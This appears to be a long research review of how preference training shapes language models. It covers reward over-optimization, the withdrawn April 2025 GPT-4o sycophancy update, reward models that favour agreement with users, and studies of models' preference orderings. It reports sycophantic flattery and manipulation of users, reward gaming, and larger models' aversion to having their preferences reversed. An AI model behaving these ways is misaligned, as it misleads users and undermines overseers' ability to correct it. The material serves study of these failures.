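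Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two starting models and found that one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is the cause, since each additional word lowers a text's probability. The imbalance may therefore be weak evidence of the models' opinions. A model could express two views equally often, each in many wordings, and still give very unequal probabilities to any two particular texts.

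They measured the mismatch between the relative probabilities that the policy and the reward model assign to two answers, where 0 is a perfect match. At β = 1, standard training left a mismatch of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Their alternative training method rewards entropy among answers to which the starting model gives reasonably high probability. It reduced the mismatch to 1.57 and 0.68, but more than doubled the length of Llama's answers. Under standard training, Llama barely changed, ending at a KL of only 0.01 from its starting model. Its mismatch of 2.23 therefore mostly reflects an imbalance inherited from the starting model, and is weak evidence that training amplified anything.

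### Other reasons for uniform answers

Language models in 2026 still often repeat the same answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a uniformly random choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all had the same meaning. Some of that repetition is desirable, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and a truthful model should often give the same answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the largest drop in diversity comes at different training stages in different model families, and that some models are more varied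 than the data they are meant to match.

Some of this uniformity may come from amplifying a small shared preference. Annotators tend to prefer text to which the starting model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. If the starting model produces a conventional phrase 3 times as often as an alternative, and 55% of annotators prefer the conventional phrase, the policy at β = 0.1 will produce it 22 times as often. The alternative can nearly disappear even if no group of annotators has a strong preference.

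A model's outputs can also become uniform without any majority preference. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies training that rewards every correct solution equally. In its simplified model, which has no KL penalty, the correct solution that is most likely at the start eventually displaces the others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small β can have a similar effect when the network cannot represent the ideal policy, because a narrow policy that reliably earns reward then beats a varied one that sometimes fails. Repetitive output therefore doesn't prove that training exaggerated a majority preference.

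### How far real training goes

The power law describes a fully optimized policy, and developers such as Meta stop training earlier. In a simple two-answer policy, the push toward the better answer is proportional to the reward margin. An 80:20 split has about seven times the margin of a 55:45 split, so a short run would make the policy decisive on clear majorities well before close ones. Xiao and colleagues agree that early stopping reduces the bias but say it doesn't remove it, since training still has the same target.

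However, a policy can go from an even split between two answers to always giving one of them while adding only 0.69 to the KL for that prompt. At β = 0.1, this adds a penalty of 0.07, less than the 0.10 in reward that the policy gains even when preferences split 55:45. (The ideal policy stops at 88:12 because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward.) The penalty alone therefore protects minority answers only weakly.

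Whether a policy should preserve minority answers depends on why annotators disagreed. If everyone prefers the correct answer but 20% of labels are mistakes, a policy that gives that answer a million times as often as the wrong one has removed the noise. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF may be random error, and they found that SPL worked best at settings between standard training and exact proportionality. If the 20% instead come from low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, the same policy will almost never tell them about it.

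Matching the annotators' split isn't always the right goal for opinions either. Each user usually sees one answer, so a policy that recommends lower taxes to one user in ten doesn't show anyone the range of views. An answer that describes all four proposals would show users that range, even if the policy gave the same answer every time.

### When the score rises and quality falls

When the reward model misrepresents the annotators' preferences, strong optimization amplifies those errors too, and the policy can get worse by the annotators' own standards. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

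An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how it follows from the same formula. A starting model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. The ordinary answers have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the rare one has 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a superficial feature. Only the rare answer has that feature, so the rewards are 0.54 and 0.36 for the ordinary answers and 0.64 for the rare one.

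| Policy | Share of rare answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

As β falls, quality improves at first because the policy shifts from the mediocre ordinary answer to the good one. When it falls further, the policy shifts to the worst answer, while the reward keeps rising.

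Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the original measurements at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models and then optimized policies against them. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the large model's score followed

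true score = d · (a − b · d),

where d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for PPO had a similar shape but fell more slowly. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping, since a policy at a given distance from the start was equally good with or without it, although they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

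The labels in this experiment were perfectly consistent, because the large model always favored the answer it scored higher. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require inconsistent labels. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors in the scores would slow the rise in quality without reversing it. If such errors made up half the variance in scores, half of each gain in score would reflect a real gain in quality. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better among the training examples, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. By the same reasoning, random slips by annotators should mostly make optimization less effective, while errors that favor a particular feature are more likely to make the policy worse.

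A rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. But the problem can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality.

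Collecting new labels as the policy changes helps reduce over-optimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, collecting new simulated comparisons of the latest policy's answers in each round. Over-optimization shrank but was still present after the fourth round, and for most methods the gains leveled off after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

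More labels of the same kind improve a policy only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds that the best true reward a policy can reach grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The theory also implies that the KL a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because moving the policy any further exploits the reward model's errors. The experiments tested both best-of-N and the ideal policy formula, again using a large reward model in place of people.

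### Decisive answers without a single goal

The power law applies to each prompt separately, so a policy's near-certainty doesn't show that it has one firm objective. Suppose 80% of labels favor practical steps when a tradesperson asks about the light switch, and 80% favor calling an electrician when a parent asks. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the policy will favor the steps for the tradesperson and the electrician for the parent, each by about a million to one.

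The formula doesn't compare the two conversations. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the parent would leave the ideal policy unchanged, so the policy doesn't depend on which conversation matters more. A coherent objective would have to specify that.

If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the policy has to respond to both groups in the same way. When 55% of the labels come from conversations with tradespeople, 53% of all labels favor the steps, and the policy gives them 77% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. Here training does make the average of conflicting preferences more extreme, but only across conversations that the policy can't tell apart.

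Real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, which the power law doesn't account for, so training could still produce tendencies that run across contexts. These tendencies most likely involve features that raise the reward almost everywhere, such as length and agreement with the user. The DPO study found that smaller models relied more heavily on length, and Shapira and colleagues proved that optimization increases agreement when agreement is correlated with higher reward among the starting model's answers. But a habit that appears in every conversation isn't necessarily a goal, since a policy can write long answers everywhere without doing anything to bring about more of them in the future.

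## User approval as a reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too sycophantic. Sycophancy means endorsing what users believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other training changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement with their own views, so the response that earns a thumbs-up depends on the user. A reward built from many such ratings can still teach a model to agree with users whatever their views.

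### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to the night of April 29, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with details of training and testing.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

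OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of user feedback and improvements to memory, which carries information over from earlier chats. The first account describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the new element seems to have been a separate reward based on them.

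Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. According to the investigation, engineers built many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful, and released the one that users preferred and came back to most. This is much like best-of-N sampling with whole models in place of answers, so user approval influenced the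 result both as a reward and in the choice of version.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

The May account is fairly careful about which statements are facts and which are guesses.

| Statement | How OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | As fact |
| The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic | As fact |
| The combined changes caused the shift | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
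| The changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither account describes a version trained without the new reward, which would be the obvious way to test the explanation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded internally that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That conclusion is firmer than the public statement, but the thumbs reward can't fully explain the sycophancy. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, before the April changes, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

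OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try models early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities, because one default can't suit 500 million people.

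### Agreement in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found a preference for agreement in ordinary comparison labels. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features. The regression predicted people's choices correctly on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made an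 answer more likely to be preferred.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements had an advantage because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. The figures therefore show how a reward model can fail under heavy optimization more than how it scores typical answers.

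Unlike a comparison label, a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and it comes only from users who choose to click. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing commercial chat models, reports that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. Models trained to predict the ratings picked up this bias, and the paper likens the result to the ChatGPT episode. The developers used the predicted ratings only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, not as a direct reward.

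The effect of such a reward also depends on its weight. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models partly on predictions of which messages would receive a "Love Reaction". The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight and to 2.8% with a heavy one. Only the model trained with the heavy weight began to repeat "bye" over and over.

### How opposite opinions teach one habit

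Suppose that half of the people who ask about replacing a light switch think the job is simple, and half think it needs an electrician. In each group, 60% prefer the answer that endorses their own view. If the prompts don't reveal the users' views, the pooled labels split evenly and the reward model scores both answers the same. If users state their views, the reward model learns to score the answer that agrees with them 0.41 higher, whether it gives practical steps or recommends an electrician. Across the two groups combined, it still favors neither piece of advice.

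The pattern gets stronger with more subjects. Users' opinions about wiring, diets and politics can cancel out, but agreeing with the user raises approval on every subject. Agreement is then a single feature that accounts for labels across all subjects, and it can carry over to subjects that nobody labeled. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about annotators, whose bias can favor agreement with users on both sides of an issue.

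However, users don't always approve of responses that agree with their plans. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) simulates users of a therapy chatbot, some of whom want it to affirm their decision to overspend while others want it to tell them not to. A policy that always endorsed the spending would please only the first group, but one that worked out what each user wanted to hear would please both. OpenAI's accounts don't show which policy GPT-4o had learned.

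### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues derive how much a reward of this kind changes behavior. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. For the ideal policy,

change in agreement rate = Cov( g(y), exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) / Z(x).

The covariance measures whether, among the starting model's answers, the agreeing ones tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. Z(x) is the average exponentiated reward over all of the starting model's answers. The paper's own β is the inverse of the KL weight, so its formula multiplies the reward by β. The result follows directly from the earlier formula for the ideal policy.

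For example, suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction, and β is 0.05. With the corrections' reward set at 0, the exponentiated reward is e² = 7.39 for agreement and 1 for correction. Then

Z = 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.92,
covariance = 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) = 1.34,
change = 1.34 / 2.92 = 0.46.

Agreement rises from 30% to 76%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of annotators preferred the agreeing answer. That is 2.5 points above an even split, less than half the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. As in the power law for single answers, training amplifies a slight preference among annotators into a large change in the model's behavior.

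The formula also shows how changes that look safe separately could together make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI suspected. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing with the user 0.15 lower than correcting them, and two changes each raise the score for agreeing by 0.1. With the same starting model and β, the policy agrees 2% of the time with neither change, 14% with one and 54% with both. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing each change alone may not reveal the problem.

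Shapira and colleagues point out that optimization has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. This protection is limited. A model that starts at 1% agreement ends at 7% in the first example, but above 99% at β = 0.01.

Strong optimization can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers have a higher average reward, because exponentiating the reward gives rare high scores extra weight. Suppose a model agrees half the time, and agreeing answers all score 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, but one in ten is excellent and scores 3, so corrections average only 0.3. At β = 2 agreement rises to 55%, while at β = 0.5 it falls to 15% because the policy mostly produces the excellent corrections. Agreement can also increase despite a lower average reward if a few agreeing answers are unusually persuasive.

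For best-of-N sampling, the change in agreement is N times the covariance between agreement and the (N − 1)th power of the answer's reward percentile. This depends only on how the reward ranks the answers. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, choosing the best of four answers also raises agreement from 30% to 76%.

### When biased labels produce a biased reward

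The theorem takes the reward as given. The reward comes from the labeler bias described earlier, which is the average log-odds that annotators prefer agreement to correction. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this bias equals the average difference in reward between answers that agree and answers that correct.

If the model doesn't hold, a positive bias in the labels ensures that the fitted reward favors agreement only when the bias exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the share of annotators who prefer agreement, and all the actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and shares between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to a majority of about 55.5%. A smaller bias might not carry over to the fitted reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which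 the labels favor agreement by 0.316, but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.066.

They also suggest reasons for the bias. Annotators may find agreement kinder or more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and prefer the answer they believe. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so the researchers conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent labeling does. They haven't tested this, but it is directly relevant to ChatGPT, where users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also judged answers to their own prompts, which may have contributed to the preference that Sharma and colleagues found.

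### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max( 0, β · log( M₁ / M₀ ) ),

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. They prove that, among all policies that agree no more than the starting model does, this penalty gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. In the first example, λ is 0.05 × log(7.39) = 0.1. This cancels the reward gap exactly and brings agreement back from 76% to 30%.

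The penalty does not address the remaining 30%, because it only prevents an increase. Calculating λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they derive a single value that holds average agreement steady, although agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Any version of the penalty needs a detector for agreement, and they warn that neutral wording is hard to tell from soft endorsement and that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

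OpenAI later did something similar when training GPT-5, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new reward.

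Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained GPT-5 was colder, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A company still has an incentive to seek approval even if it adds a penalty in training.

### Where rewards favor correction

Reward models favor agreement with the user on only a minority of prompts. Shapira and colleagues took questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection such as "Are you sure?", and had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models.

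The direction of the gap predicted whether optimization increased or decreased sycophancy. As N grew in best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from, but it came from a separate public release, so it is weaker evidence that the measured gaps caused the increase.

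The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. The researchers produced one kind of answer by telling the model to support the user and the other by telling it to put accuracy first. The reward models may have responded partly to the resulting tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some questions, such as one about the model's favorite color, had no correct answer.

Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from another Anthropic model, the selected answers repeated fewer of users' mistakes and agreed less often with their wrong guesses. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

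*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces this earlier origin in 13 versions of open models. Even models trained only to predict text shifted toward an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and they shifted more when the source was a professor than when it was unreliable. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models mostly kept their correct answers. The released assistants dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

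Preference training did not consistently make models more likely to drop correct answers. In the Tülu 3 family, the version fine-tuned on example answers did so the most, and DPO then reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every training stage. These results come from multiple-choice tests on small models, and dropping a correct answer differs from the flattery that users saw in GPT-4o, so they can't establish what caused the April episode. They do suggest that rewarding approval acts on habits a model already partly has.

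Those habits may come from several mechanisms inside the model, even if they look like one tendency from outside. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from its 14th layer onward. The kinds also relied on different attention circuits and responded most strongly to different inputs. Rewarding approval could therefore strengthen several separate mechanisms at once, and a penalty that suppresses one might leave the others in place.

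## One preference ordering or several in trained models

A reward function ranks the possible answers to each prompt, but it doesn't determine how the trained model would rank outcomes across prompts. In two studies, researchers asked models to choose between pairs of options and checked whether the choices fit a single ranking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ranking fits models' choices better as the models get larger. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that several rankings often fit the choices better than one.

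### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model chose each one.

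They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome its own mean utility and standard deviation and predicts choices with the formula Fang and colleagues used for annotators. If the fitted utilities correctly predict held-out comparisons, the trained model's choices mostly follow one ranking.

Prediction accuracy rose steadily with model size. In the largest models, three random outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if coin flips decided each preference. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results in larger models, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

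The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabeled the options, or put long software logs before the questions.

One result is directly relevant to correcting a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and had the models compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. One would expect an agent with a coherent objective to answer this way, but the researchers caution that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

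### Order effects as a sign of indifference

Models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

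However, a constant bias toward "A" would produce the same pattern without true indifference. Suppose a model prefers the car by a margin of 1, and being option A adds 3 to an option's margin. The model chooses the car 98% of the time when the car is option A (a margin of 4) and 12% of the time when it is option B (a margin of −2). The average is 55%, which looks close to indifference, but without the bias the model would choose the car 73% of the time. Averaging would improve the fit under either explanation because it removes most of the effect of position.

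Order effects also occur when models have an overall preference. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 17 model configurations choose between their own earlier answers and alternatives the researchers supplied. All 17 tended to prefer their own answers, but the order of the options still changed how often each did so. This effect could come mostly from the closest comparisons, which would fit Mazeika and colleagues' explanation.

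*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested one of Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favored some countries over others. The researchers had asked about each pair in both orders, so averaging over order did not turn the model's stated indifference into an even split.

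Khan and colleagues conclude that the form of the question largely creates such preferences. GPT-4o may instead have weak preferences that it reports only when it must choose. HelpSteer2's annotators often reported weak preferences when they had to choose between answers that they had scored as equally helpful. Either way, a forced choice can make a slight or nonexistent preference look firm.

### Testing for a single noisy ordering

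Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with about 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which US city had the larger population and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs. To limit framing and order effects, the researchers used four wordings, both orders of each pair and random letters as labels.

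They looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the deficit is 0.20, even though the preferences don't form a cycle.

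A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such deficits. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A, A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C. A should therefore always beat C, but it does only 60% of the time, a deficit of 0.40. A single model that followed the first ranking 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time would have the same deficit.

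Chance can also produce small deficits, because each pair has only a limited number of recorded choices. To estimate how large these deficits would be, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their Borda counts. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowered the predicted win rate. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets from it and compared their average deficits with those in the real data.

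The real deficits were significantly larger in nearly every case, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. Some preferences formed cycles. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single noisy ordering can explain these choices is too strong, because their test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation. Suppose A has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. A beats B 69% of the time, and B almost always beats C, but A beats C only 84% of the time. A single ranking with uneven noise can therefore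 violate strong stochastic transitivity. But it can't produce a true cycle of majority choices, so cases like the athlete, the executive and the old woman are better evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' model than the average deficit is.

### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. For each choice, one ranking k applies with probability w_k:

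P(A preferred to B) = sum over k of w_k · [ α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) · σ( r_k(A) − r_k(B) ) ].

Here r_k is an item's score in ranking k, and α_k is the chance of picking at random, which accounts for models sometimes refusing to decide or saying they are choosing arbitrarily. With one ranking and no random picks, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The effective number of orderings depends on how evenly the choices are split among the rankings. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90:10 split counts as about 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks fits that converged poorly.

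| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

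The human choices came from the Moral Machine, an earlier online experiment about self-driving cars. The most common human ranking (59% of choices) favored sparing children and pregnant women, and the second (26%) favored sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the first. The human figure of 2.57 mostly reflects differences between people, whereas each model's figure comes from repeated choices by one system.

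The number of orderings varies by task as much as by model. Gemma 4 31B had one ordering on moral dilemmas but about three on jokes. Several models also had multiple orderings on factual questions, which conflicting values can't explain. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two orderings that together made up 41% of its choices, but 41st in its most common ordering. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual cases to persistent confusion about particular items and the moral ones to a plurality of values. But if confusion can produce several orderings of cities, it might also produce some of the orderings of people.

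DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is also hard to interpret because it is close to the mixture model's maximum of five rankings. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but was less accurate with five.

A model can have an effective number of 1.00 and still choose inconsistently. Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of 1.00 on moral dilemmas but failed the single-ordering test there. OLMo 3 7B had one ordering on half-lives, yet its deficit exceeded the expected level by about 0.077, almost exactly as much as DeepSeek-R1's did on moral dilemmas, where DeepSeek-R1 had 4.89 orderings. Extra orderings don't explain the inconsistency in such cases. The model might weigh several attributes differently from pair to pair, or its errors on related items might be correlated. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated errors from multiple orderings.

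The best evidence for a mixture of orderings comes from a prediction test. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and used the rest to predict the held-out choices. The mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

### Why both results could be right

These results conflict less than they seem to. Many of Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons were easy, such as a kayak against a fall in global poverty, and a model with several orderings could rank those outcomes the same way in every ordering. Chawla and colleagues compared 50 items of the same kind, where small differences matter more. Their models were also much smaller than the largest ones Mazeika and colleagues tested, and smaller models were less consistent in that earlier study.

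Neither comparison shows what preference labels contributed, because neither team compared models trained on different labels. The text used in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text, could also explain both results. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities and suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model could absorb incompatible values both from the millions of people who wrote its pretraining text and from annotators who disagree. They tested only models that had received further training after pretraining, so they can't separate the effects of these two sources.

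### Value ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, criticize the utility findings on different grounds. They argue that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new options. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a "ladder". One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. The models compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose the ladder option at least as often at each step as at the step below.

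In *Incoherent Values?*, models compared outcomes from seven-step ladders, where each step was better than the last. When both outcomes came from the same ladder, models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when each step was compared with a fixed alternative, only 59.5% of the sequences had no drop in how often models chose the outcome as it improved. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose human happiness over saving an alligator less often after two of the improvements to the happiness outcome.

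Reasoning before answering helped more than size did. GPT-5.4's score rose from 41.3% to 58.6% with reasoning, and the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. The mid-sized version scored higher than both, at 74.3% with reasoning.

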